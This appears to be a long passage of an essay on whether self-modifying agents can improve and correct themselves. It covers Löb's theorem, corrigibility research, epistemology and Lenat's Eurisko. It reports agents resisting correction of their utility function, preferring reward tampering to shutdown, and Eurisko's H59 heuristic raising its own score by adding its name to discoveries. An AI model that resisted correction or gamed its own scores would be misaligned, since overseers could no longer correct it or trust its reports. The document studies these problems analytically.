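Proofs may still be useful for narrower claims. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in software verification and language models makes it worth requiring proofs for self-modifications again. For example, a sorting program might be required to prove that its new code always returns the same records in sorted order, while tests on real lists would show whether it is faster.

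### The Löbian obstacle

A rewrite can also change how the agent will reason and act. The rewrite's value then depends on decisions that the new version, or successor, hasn't yet made. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* considers how an agent could reason reliably about successors far more intelligent than itself. The agent can't work out all their decisions in advance, because it would have to be as intelligent as they are, so it needs a general reason to trust them.

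Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from its axioms that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that has the same axioms, follows the same rule and finds proofs faster. The agent can easily prove that the successor will take only actions the successor has proved safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, the agent must also accept that anything provable from these axioms is true. It can't consistently accept this, even though it already relies on the same axioms.

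The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement *X*, if a system can prove "if *X* is provable in this system, then *X* is true", it can also prove *X*. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove that statement.

The proof uses a self-referring sentence *L*, which states "if *L* is provable, then *X* is true". If *L* were provable, the system could check the proof and so prove that *L* is provable. Combining this with *L* would give a proof of *X*. The system can therefore prove that if *L* is provable, *X* is provable too. If it can also prove that *X* is true if provable, it can prove that if *L* is provable, *X* is true. This is *L* itself, so the system has proved *L* and can then prove *X* as above.

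An agent that trusted its axioms about every statement could use this method to prove that 0 = 1, or that any successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper. The obstacle doesn't block every rewrite. In the sorting example, the agent can calculate the new running time without relying on anything the successor will prove later.

One way round the obstacle is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. But each generation would then be worse at mathematics than the last, and the chain of successors would eventually end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this decline, but with strange side effects. In one, an agent that starts from ordinary arithmetic ends up believing that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

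Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a more practical approach. The agent can forbid its successor to act and use it only to prove theorems. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. It could replace its proof searcher with a much cleverer one but keep the old proof checker, which would check every proof before the machine acted on it. The machine wouldn't need to trust the new searcher, but it would lose the Gödel machine's freedom to rewrite all of its own code.

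Others have replaced proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, then on that supposition it already considers the statement at least 95% likely. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the reasoner avoids paradox because this self-trust gives it only limited precision about its future beliefs. For example, the sentence "my future probability for this sentence will be below 50%" is false if that probability is exactly 50%, so the reasoner shouldn't defer to that number. When it knows only that the probability will be very close to 50%, it can safely answer "about 50%".

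This is probably the most natural solution for an agent that already works with uncertain evidence, but its guarantees are approximate and concern beliefs rather than actions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two alternatives that remain consistent.

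In *Understanding Trust*, Demski treats willingness to build a successor like oneself as a test of rationality. A decision method that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice will cause, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize on the table. Once the predictor has acted, taking both prizes always gains more, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. But if an agent using the theory could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would choose to become one that leaves the smaller prize, because the large prize would then probably be in the box.

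### Why an agent keeps its utility function

In Newcomb's problem, the agent changes how it makes decisions but still wants the same prizes. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to keep their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent pursue it too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues work out when this argument holds.

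Their example is a chess program whose utility function rewards winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace this function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose it would win 60 of its next 100 games with its present function, but only five after the change, because it would no longer have a reason to play well. Whether it makes the change depends on how it calculates the value of the future.

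| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects future moves to come from | Value if it keeps its function | Value if it changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present or its future program | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present program | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future program | 60 | 5 |

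The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will be perfectly satisfied afterwards. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise the change will affect how it plays, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible program, every program it later adopts will act as well as the first, judged by the agent's original utility function.

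So Omohundro's conclusion applies only to agents that foresee how a change will affect their behaviour and judge the result by their current utility function. The proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. A realistic chess program would keep its utility function but might still tamper with the software that reports who won.

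The Gödel machine also judges rewrites by its present utility function. Schmidhuber allows it to adopt a new utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better by the old one. For example, the owner of the sorting program might offer it twice as much computing time if its utility function also rewarded saving memory. The program could make that change if it could prove that it would then sort more lists.

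This protects a bad utility function as well as a good one. Suppose the self-modifying forecaster that always says "no tornado" is a realistic agent, and someone like Gilbert offers to replace its standard with a measure of skill. The forecaster expects that it would then start predicting tornadoes again and get fewer forecasts right. That would be worse by its present standard, so it has a reason to refuse.

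Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist when designers try to correct a badly specified utility function. They add that, similarly, if designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. An agent made to try unfamiliar actions to gather information may also remove that behaviour when it expects exploring to lower its score, and so lose some of the evidence that could have shown it was wrong.

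Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that can shut down, and receive no further reward, or tamper with their reward so that every later step gives them more than twice the normal maximum. An agent that maximises its total reward will prefer tampering to shutting down. The paper proves that, across this class of problems, no single reward function can meet all five criteria for corrigibility that Soares and others proposed in 2015.

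But designers may be able to use the method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) to convert an agent's goal into one that leads it to accept updates through designated channels. Under the paper's conditions, the agent acts as it would if its original goal were guaranteed to survive every such update. It therefore loses nothing by leaving the channels open and has no incentive to modify itself deliberately. The method still depends on somebody noticing that the goal is wrong and sending the update.

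## Whether an agent can correct its own standard

An agent that could notice that its goal was wrong would not need someone else to correct it. The objection's third premise, that knowledge cannot reveal its own errors, implies that no agent can do this. Philosophers have long argued about whether people can check their own ways of judging, and most of their arguments apply to machines with little change.

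### The problem of the criterion

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, explains the difficulty with a comparison from Descartes. Anyone can sort a pile of apples, because good and bad apples look, feel and taste different. Sorting true beliefs from false ones is harder because it takes a method, and some methods are bad. The obvious way to find a good method is to see which one picks out true beliefs, but that requires already knowing which beliefs are true.

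Chisholm describes three responses. A "methodist" starts with a method and accepts whatever beliefs it approves. A "particularist" starts with beliefs about particular cases and works out a method from them. A sceptic holds that neither can come first and concludes that nobody can know anything. David Hume, one of Chisholm's methodists, trusted only what came from sensation and ended up unable to say whether physical objects exist. The particularist G. E. Moore was sure that he had a hand and rejected any theory that implied he couldn't know it.

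Chisholm sides with Moore but admits that he can't do so without begging the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that the other two responses also beg the question. Even the sceptic assumes that neither starting point can be known without the other.

A self-modifying agent with a single fixed score is a methodist, because it judges every case by that score. The forecaster that accepted any edit that raised its percentage correct had no grounds to object when those edits led it to stop predicting tornadoes. Gilbert could object because he in effect reasoned as a particularist. He was more certain that a forecaster who never looks at a weather map has no skill than he was that the percentage was a good measure of skill. An agent could do the same only if some of its judgments about particular cases didn't come from its score.

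### Epistemic circularity

Suppose someone wants to show that the senses are reliable. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gives an example in which one person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and another looks and confirms it. Many such checks would build a track record, with perhaps 97% of the beliefs correct. But every check relies on the senses. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photographs, and a chain of instruments ends with somebody reading a dial.

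Alston calls this epistemic circularity. An argument has this fault when it defends a source of belief with premises that come from the same source. Anyone who uses the premises is already relying on the conclusion, even though the conclusion isn't one of the premises, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument.

Alston suspects that nobody can defend perception, memory or reasoning in any other way. He thinks the arguments still have some worth, because if the senses really are reliable, the checks are good evidence that they are. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his later admission that the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. If the ball is reliable, its own track record can show that it is, but this doesn't help someone decide whether to trust it.

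The same article describes a case by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has never checked her car's fuel gauge. Each time she looks at it, she notes the reading and, because she trusts the gauge, notes that the tank holds that much fuel. After a hundred looks, she concludes that the gauge has been right a hundred times. She would have reached the same conclusion if the needle had been stuck at "full" all along. A language model that grades its own answers risks a similar mistake.

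Roxanne may be able to do better without any new information. Suppose she remembers driving 600 miles since she last bought fuel, and believes that the car can't go that far on one tank. A reading of "full" then contradicts her other beliefs. Her memory could be at fault instead of the gauge, but she can tell that something is wrong because her memory doesn't depend on the gauge.

A stricter rule that forbade her to rely on any source until she had shown it was reliable would lead back to Chisholm's problem. She would need a second source to check the first, then a third to check the second. Requiring all her beliefs to fit together is not enough either, because her beliefs about the stuck gauge would fit together if she had no memory of the mileage.

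### Repairs at sea

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, without ever putting into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. The sorting program whose logs show a missing record is in this position. It can use the logs to test the routine, and later use the repaired routine to test the logs, but it can't test both at once because it would have nothing to test them against.

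Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is a way of deciding which of one's beliefs and intuitions to revise. A person adds some, drops some and gives others more or less weight until the whole set provides the best overall explanation.

Suppose a chess program has a rule against giving up its queen for a lesser piece, but rates one such sacrifice as an excellent move. It calculates further and finds that the sacrifice forces checkmate, so it adds an exception to the rule. In another game, it finds that a sacrifice it rated just as highly loses, so it keeps the rule and lowers the move's rating. The program is neither a strict methodist, which would always keep the rule, nor a strict particularist, which would always keep the rating.

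Neurath's sailors and the chess program both need something sound to work with, and neither method covers the case where every part is unsound.

### Examining reasoning with the same reasoning

In his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky asks why he believes the sun will rise tomorrow. Past sunrises are evidence only if the future resembles the past, and he believes it will because it has done so before. He sees no way out of this loop. Even if he trusted a computer program instead of his own mind, he would have used his own mind to choose the program.

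Yudkowsky recommends that people keep examining an assumption with everything they currently believe, even though those beliefs partly rest on it, rather than declare that it needs no justification and stop asking about it. He says that anyone who finds a flaw in a principle should change it and then look again using the improved version.

This differs from assuming the conclusion because the examination can turn up reasons for distrust. When Yudkowsky asks whether he should trust his brain, he finds specific reasons for doubt, such as the fact that it evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. He also finds a reason for some confidence, because natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at prediction.

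He contrasts this with a sheet of paper with two statements on it: that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself completely. But Yudkowsky wants a plausible account of how a belief came to match the world, and no process connects the writing on the sheet to any helium.

He also observes that people who lose their religious faith notice problems while they still believe, such as unanswered prayers or a story that makes no sense even on the religion's own terms. They don't first empty their minds and start again. A set of beliefs can therefore contain enough to expose its own faults.

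### A standard that is coherent and wrong

Yudkowsky also describes imaginary beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a rule that always fails, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!", since by their rule past failures make success more likely.

Their reply is consistent, as a small calculation shows. Laplace's rule makes an outcome more likely the more often it has happened. The beings could reverse it by swapping the two counts in its formula. After *M* days with a sunrise and *N* days without one, they would give the next sunrise a probability of

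(*N* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Suppose the sun has risen on all 1,000 days so far. On the first day, when both rules gave even odds, the user of Laplace's rule guessed that it would rise and the beings guessed that it wouldn't. Each side now applies its rule twice, once to the sun and once to its own record of right and wrong predictions.

| | Laplace's rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the sun rises tomorrow | 1,001/1,002 | 1/1,002 |
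| Record so far | 1,000 right | 1,000 wrong |
| Probability that tomorrow's prediction is right | 1,001/1,002 | 1,001/1,002 |

Both rules pass with the same score when each is used to judge itself. If the reversed rule had been right 1,000 times, following it would have led the beings to stop trusting it.

The reversed rule doesn't break the laws of probability either. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one white ball, and after each draw someone returns the ball along with an extra one of the other colour. After *M* red draws and *N* white ones, the probability of drawing red is exactly (*N* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). Yudkowsky gives a simpler example, in which an urn starts with ten balls of each colour. After someone removes three red and six white, the next ball is red with probability 7/11, whereas Laplace's rule would give 4/11. Expecting the future to differ from the past is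 sensible for some urns, but someone who applied the reversed rule to the sun would keep wrongly predicting that it won't rise.

Coherence is therefore not enough to make a standard right. Yudkowsky agrees, and suggests that most randomly generated minds would still be wrong after making all their beliefs consistent. He answers that natural selection shaped human minds, so they are not random. This explains well why people can usually trust their expectations about the future, but it relies on a process outside any one mind. An agent whose designer had given it the reversed rule would have no such history.

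The beings could correct their rule if they gave Laplace's rule even a one-in-a-million chance of being the right one and compared the two rules by how probable each made the events that actually happened. For *n* sunrises in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). The reversed rule gives 1/(*n* + 1)!, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* + 1. The evidence favours Laplace's rule by a factor of *n*!. After ten sunrises this factor is 3,628,800, which raises the beings' confidence in Laplace's rule from one in a million to about 78%.

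If they already remember all ten sunrises, they need only do the calculation. But the calculation works because they have a second way of judging rules that doesn't share the first one's error. If they also preferred whichever rule had made the actual events least probable, their memories would only strengthen their mistake.

### What self-criticism can and cannot find

An agent with no new input can find contradictions among its beliefs, as the sorting program did with its logs. It can notice that something has failed by its own standard, for instance when it expected an edit to save 20% of the running time but its records show that it saved 2%. It can also compare two of its methods and investigate wherever they disagree. None of this requires proving that its reasoning as a whole is sound, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent it.

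Comparing methods can catch most errors if the errors are independent. Suppose two sorting routines each fail on 1% of lists, and a failure by one doesn't make a failure by the other more likely. Out of a million lists, about 19,800 will make exactly one routine fail, and the disagreement will show that something is wrong. Only about 100 will make both fail.

Now suppose both routines use the same alphabet table, which puts Ö after Z, as in Swedish, but the customers are German and expect to find it with O. The two routines will agree on every list. A single customer complaint would reveal the mistake, but running the routines a million more times or adding a third that uses the same table would not.

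So the third premise is false for errors that conflict with something else the agent knows or does, and true for errors that all its methods share. An agent usually can't tell on its own how many of these shared errors it has.

### Eurisko's scores

Lenat's program Eurisko made errors of both kinds. Its predecessor, AM, had rediscovered a good deal of elementary mathematics before it stalled. According to *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines but didn't lead to them. Lenat blamed this on AM's inability to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the new areas it reached. He designed Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts. It stored both in the same format, so its heuristics could examine and change one another (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*).

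Eurisko scored the "worth" of its concepts and heuristics from 0 to 1,000, and gave some concepts two scores. The energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had one score for how useful it was on a ship. This score depended on the game's rules, and fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to the gun. The other score was Eurisko's own assessment of how useful the concept had been in its research. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program looked for analogies with other weapons and found little.

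Sometimes Eurisko caught its own mistakes. The heuristic H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, which required several conditions to hold at once. Eurisko made a looser version by replacing "and" with "or". Eurisko's records showed that the new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, followed each only some of the time, and recorded how well each worked. One that became permanent was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

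It didn't catch H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, which soon had a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what H59 was doing so well. After monitoring it, he found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 was an excellent heuristic by Eurisko's standard, and any other score based on the same lists would also have rated it highly. The program could perhaps have exposed H59 by switching it off and checking whether discoveries became rarer, since that test doesn't depend on the names. But nothing in its records gave it a reason to try. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because heuristics with full access to the code could also change any safeguard. He finally put a small part of the program in protected code that the rest couldn't modify.

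Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. It was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko had more success with its own code when it could run a test. It learned that EQ, a quick equality check in the programming language Lisp, was a special case of a more general check, EQUAL. When it added the quick check to the front of the general one, the general one became faster, which surprised Lenat and exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp. But when Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code, most of the changes introduced errors, as did every attempt to change the part of the program that controlled everything else.

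### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko couldn't work in most sciences because it couldn't carry out experiments. Lenat's earlier paper *The Nature of Heuristics* explains that a program can most easily gather its own data in fields that fit entirely inside a computer, such as mathematics, programming and games. One of the games he chose was Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships.

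Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko then altered the fleet and simulated battles between different versions. After each battle it proposed several design rules that could explain the result, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule passed, it built new fleets that followed one rule but broke the others, and simulated battles between them. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved, lowered their scores and tried a very different design.

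Eurisko entered a fleet of 96 ships in the 1981 national tournament. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of one enormous gun. It found one of the stranger ships by accident, when the only survivor of a losing fleet was a tiny lifeboat that the winners could never hit. Eurisko added a similar ship to its fleet, then searched for a design that could destroy one in case an opponent had the same idea.

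Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost five, leaving 81 ships against 15. The count then fell to 70 against 11 and, two exchanges later, to 46 against one. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before, but its fleet won the tournament. The opponent in the final surrendered after Lenat pointed out that if his side were losing, it could leave only its unhittable ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, and could repeat this forever.

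The organisers changed the rules for 1982, among other things banning repairs to damaged ships. Many of Eurisko's designs became useless, but its more general heuristics still worked. One was that the best choice is usually close to the extreme but not at it. Eurisko produced a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again. According to LessWrong's wiki, the organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered a third time.

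Lenat contributed a great deal to these victories. Eurisko ran for about 1,300 hours, and roughly every 12 hours he looked through the results, deleting heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program invented all the unusual designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and removed faulty rules that Eurisko would have taken far too long to correct.

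He had also designed the language in which Eurisko expressed its heuristics. When he first applied AM's methods to heuristics, the results were almost always useless, because each heuristic consisted of large blocks of code that a small change would usually break. The results improved as he divided the code into pieces with specific purposes, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to three. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also emphasise how much such programs depend on how they represent ideas.

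The 60/40 split is Lenat's own estimate, and for decades outsiders could do little to check it because he kept the code private. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that enthusiasts found the program in Stanford's archives in 2023 and that one of them has since got it running. People can now study how Eurisko worked, but that doesn't settle how much Lenat contributed to the winning fleets.

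In the simulated battles, the rules of the game decided whether a fleet won. Eurisko's internal scores had no such check, so H59 could raise its own worth by adding its name to a list. The battles needed no human opponents, since the simulator ran on Eurisko's own computer and the program fought only fleets that it had designed or that Lenat had supplied.

Eurisko's simulator could not show whether the rules it applied were any good. Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) gives the example of a program that studies physics in a simulator built on Newton's laws. The program might rediscover those laws or find a new way to write them, but it could never discover relativity, because the simulator leaves it out. Eurisko's simulator was built on the rules of the game Traveller, under which a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10 and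 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit still left enough crew. The design exploited a flaw in how the game modelled war, but by Eurisko's own standard it was simply a good way to build a ship.

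## What selection and competition supply

The fifth premise of the objection is that only competition supplies correction without limit. The best evidence for it is natural selection, which produced eyes and brains although nobody designed them or defined improvement. An agent that compares its own methods won't find the errors they all share, and a fixed test stops helping once the agent has reached the top score. Rivals that are also improving can keep exposing weaknesses that nobody thought to test for.

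Suppose a company sells a sorting program that puts Ö after Z and passes all the company's tests. A rival then offers German customers a program that sorts Ö with O, and they switch. The company loses sales before anyone there has considered that languages order letters differently, and it can't win the customers back by rating its own program highly.

### Blind variation and selective retention

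The psychologist Donald Campbell developed the most general version of this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he coined that term in 1974 for the attempt to answer questions about knowledge from an evolutionary point of view. His last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), restates his 1960 thesis that every genuine increase in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention. This process requires a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving and copying the selected ones.

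Campbell used "blind" to mean that the variations go beyond what anyone could foresee. An explorer that already knew which attempts would succeed would only be using knowledge it had, not gaining any. An attempt that leads to a real discovery therefore starts out no better informed than the attempts that fail, and the environment determines which succeed.

Most guesses are partly informed, so this sounds too strong. A chemist looking for a drug might test 20 promising compounds out of a million. Campbell answered that the knowledge behind the chemist's choice came from earlier rounds of blind trial, and that the chemist now uses it to do some of the selecting in advance. He called such shortcuts vicarious because they stand in for selection by life and death. An animal that can see a cliff doesn't have to walk over the edge to learn about it. A blind person who explores a room with a cane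 still makes trial movements, but the mistakes do little harm.

Principia Cybernetica describes these inner selectors as a nested hierarchy, in which a selector can itself vary. The sorting program's test suite is an inner selector that stands in for customers. If customers complain about something the tests missed, the company can change the tests, and later edits must pass the new ones.

Critics have questioned the content and scope of the thesis. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, considers the objection that the thesis is true by definition, since anything an explorer could foresee doesn't count as new. The chapter replies that the thesis can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute. Christophe Heintz thinks Campbell's project is still worthwhile, but criticises the assumption that science evolves by blind variation and selective retention.

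Campbell came to think that selection alone doesn't justify a belief. He noticed that his model fitted the Appalachian churches his grandfather belonged to as well as it fitted science. Churches also vary, split and compete for members, and a doctrine can spread because it holds a congregation together, whether or not it is true. Portuguese likewise evolved from Latin without adapting to Portugal, where Romanian would serve just as well with a dozen or so extra words for cork gathering.

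He concluded that the facts are only one of several "co-selectors" of a belief. Sharks and killer whales have similar shapes partly because both have to move through water, but each also kept features of its very different ancestors. Similarly, a scientific theory has to fit the evidence and also survive in a community with journals, teachers and careers. Selection improves the fit to whatever is selecting, so an agent that relies on selection still needs the right selector.

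Campbell's thesis also supports the fifth premise less than it seems to. It concerns gains that nobody could have deduced from what they already knew, so it leaves out whatever an agent can work out by computation alone. And in his account the environment does the selecting, which doesn't require rivals. For example, the walls of a room correct a blind person's movements without adapting to them.

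### Hayek on competition

The economist Friedrich Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, argues that market competition, like any contest, would be absurd if everyone knew the outcome in advance. He says economists usually assume that everyone already knows the facts competition is supposed to discover: which goods are scarce, what people want and who can produce things most cheaply.

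Much of the relevant knowledge consists of skills that people couldn't list for a government planner. A carpenter who is unusually good at repairing old windows may not think of this skill as valuable until the price of repairs rises. Hayek thought prices serve mainly to guide what people work on, rather than how hard they work. People get this guidance partly through disappointment, as when a producer finds that nobody will pay what a product costs to make.

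Hayek admitted that nobody can directly test the merits of competition in the cases that matter. An observer could measure how many of the relevant facts competition had found only by already knowing them, and then competition would be unnecessary. The available evidence is how societies that use competition compare with others, and Hayek thought history showed emphatically that they do better. Similarly, he said people accept the methods of science because they have worked better than the alternatives. Such a record may be a good reason to prefer competition, but it can't show that nothing else would work.

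He also accepted that an economy could produce more than it does under competition if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were in one place and someone could enter it into a computer. But he argued that nobody knew how to gather it. That difficulty is much smaller for knowledge an agent already holds in its own code and logs, but it remains for facts about other people, such as how German customers expect names to be sorted.

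Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, identifies two claims in this tradition: that competition makes the best use of scattered knowledge, and that it is the best way to create new knowledge. The fifth premise depends on something like the second claim, but in this lecture Hayek mostly defends the first and explicitly sets aside competition's role in technological progress.

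Market success is also hard for an agent to use as evidence that it has improved. Hayek insisted that a market serves no single ranking of goals, because its participants want different and often conflicting things. A sale shows that a customer preferred one offer to the others available, but not that the product is better by any standard its designer had in mind.

### A slow test and a fast learner

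Markets also depend on companies that don't run as markets internally. A firm usually assigns its cleaners to floors instead of having them bid for the work. The writer Gwern begins *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* with the puzzle of why firms work this way. A market can compare offers, but somebody has to think of them first, and firms often do this by planning. Large companies now solve planning problems with millions of variables.

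Gwern argues that many successful systems learn at two levels. An inner learner improves quickly from frequent but possibly misleading feedback. An outer test gives rare feedback that is hard to fake, and it removes inner learners that have gone wrong. A company may track its daily users for years, but it goes bankrupt if they never bring in enough money. Evolution likewise gave people brains that can plan decades ahead, even though reproductive success can't guide any single decision.

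The outer test alone would be a very poor way to learn. If a company's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, its owner would make many decisions about staff, shops and advertising and get a single yes or no, which wouldn't show which decisions mattered. Evolution works with this kind of feedback by producing many variants, some of which survive, but it is extremely slow.

A program that learns the video game Pong has a milder version of the same problem. In an example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it plays 100 games of 200 decisions each, winning 12 and losing 88. It then becomes more likely to repeat each of the 2,400 decisions from its wins and less likely to repeat each of the 17,600 from its losses, even though many of those were good. Over enough games, though, good decisions appear more often in wins. The program became slightly better than the game's built-in opponent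 after roughly 200,000 games.

Methods that trace causes more precisely can learn much faster. One of them, PILCO, builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. It can solve a simple balancing task within 10 attempts, while standard methods may struggle to solve it in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation to use on much harder problems.

Google DeepMind combined the two levels in a system that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. During matches, each of the 30 agents learned from points it received for events such as capturing a flag. Points came often enough for agents to learn quickly, but an agent could collect plenty of them and still lose. So after each set of matches, an outer process replaced the weaker agents with copies of the stronger ones and altered, among other things, how many points each copy gave itself for each event. These changes corrected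 the points as a proxy for winning, which remained the standard throughout.

Gwern points out that this works badly for companies because they can't copy themselves. A new division may have little in common with its successful parent. Software can be copied, so selection might improve self-modifying programs much more reliably than firms. Selection still needs a population, or at least spare copies, because an agent that permanently fails the outer test can't learn from it.

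The outer test can also be less reliable than it looks. Gwern notes that large companies sometimes survive by holding a monopoly or influencing their regulators. The outer test doesn't have to involve rivals. In a program that learns to balance a pole, the inner learner might predict which movements keep the pole steady, while the outer test measures how long the pole stays up.

### How many bits a choice conveys

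A single selection reveals little information. Picking the best of *n* variants conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Picking the best of eight therefore conveys at most three bits. It conveys less if some variants were already more likely to be the best, or if the test sometimes picks the wrong one.

The chemist's search shows how much an inner selector can contribute. If exactly one of a million compounds works, finding it takes about 19.9 bits of information. Narrowing the million to 20 that include it supplies 15.6 of those bits, and testing the 20 supplies only 4.3.

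Matches usually convey less than one bit because luck affects the result. Suppose two versions of a program are equally likely to be the better one, and the better one wins a match with probability *p*. The match then conveys

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

| Chance that the better version wins | Bits per match | Matches per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
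| 60% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | about 140 |
| 52% | 0.0012 | about 870 |

When two versions are closely matched, halving one's advantage over the other makes each match about a quarter as informative. This is awkward for an agent that improves in small steps, because each new version will usually be almost equal to the old one.

The last column is also optimistic, because later matches partly repeat information from earlier ones. If the better version wins 55% of matches, it has more wins after about 140 matches about 88% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 270 matches.

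Other kinds of outside feedback can convey much more information. A gauge that measures a bridge's sag to the nearest millimetre, over a range of 0 to 63, conveys up to six bits in one reading. Even on the optimistic count, it would take more than 800 matches between versions, at a 55% win rate, to convey as much. An agent that can get a direct measurement will often learn faster from it than from a contest, although bits don't measure how useful the information is.

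### Whose knowledge is it?

A thousand rounds of picking the best of eight convey at most 3,000 bits, as many as 375 characters of plain text at eight bits each. When such selection produces something impressive, it is reasonable to ask how much of the result came from what the programmers had already built in.

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argued that a program that works by variation and selection might create no knowledge while it runs. The knowledge might arise "only during its development by the programmer", as quoted in Nat Eliason's notes on the book. Deutsch's example is a robot whose walking program evolves. If the robot learns to walk, the evolution program may get the credit for ideas that its designer supplied.

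Torsten Reil, an Oxford researcher, told Discover that his team first gave an animated stick figure joints and gravity, then added virtual muscles and a neural network to control them. A randomly assembled network usually made the figure twitch, so the team used evolution to find one that made it walk. They had already chosen a body suited to walking and a way to control it.

Successful demonstrations also tend not to show the work behind them. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* reports that evolutionary methods generally give satisfactory results only after a lot of tuning. Each time researchers change the scoring and start again, they add some of their own knowledge.

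Deutsch proposed feeding random numbers to an evolution program for robot walking, so that nobody could accidentally build their own ideas into it, and seeing whether any knowledge appears. If it did, he would concede that creating intelligence is easier than he thinks.

The best reply comes from cases where the designers couldn't have supplied the answer. Risto Miikkulainen's group was evolving a controller for a robot arm called OSCAR-6, which had to move its fingers to a target. While adding obstacles, the researchers accidentally disabled the main motor, which turned the arm around its vertical axis, and ran the program without knowing this. Miikkulainen recalls in O'Reilly's *Risto Miikkulainen on evolutionary computation and making robots think for themselves* that the program still got the fingers to the target. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects many other examples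 of evolving programs doing things their designers didn't expect or intend.

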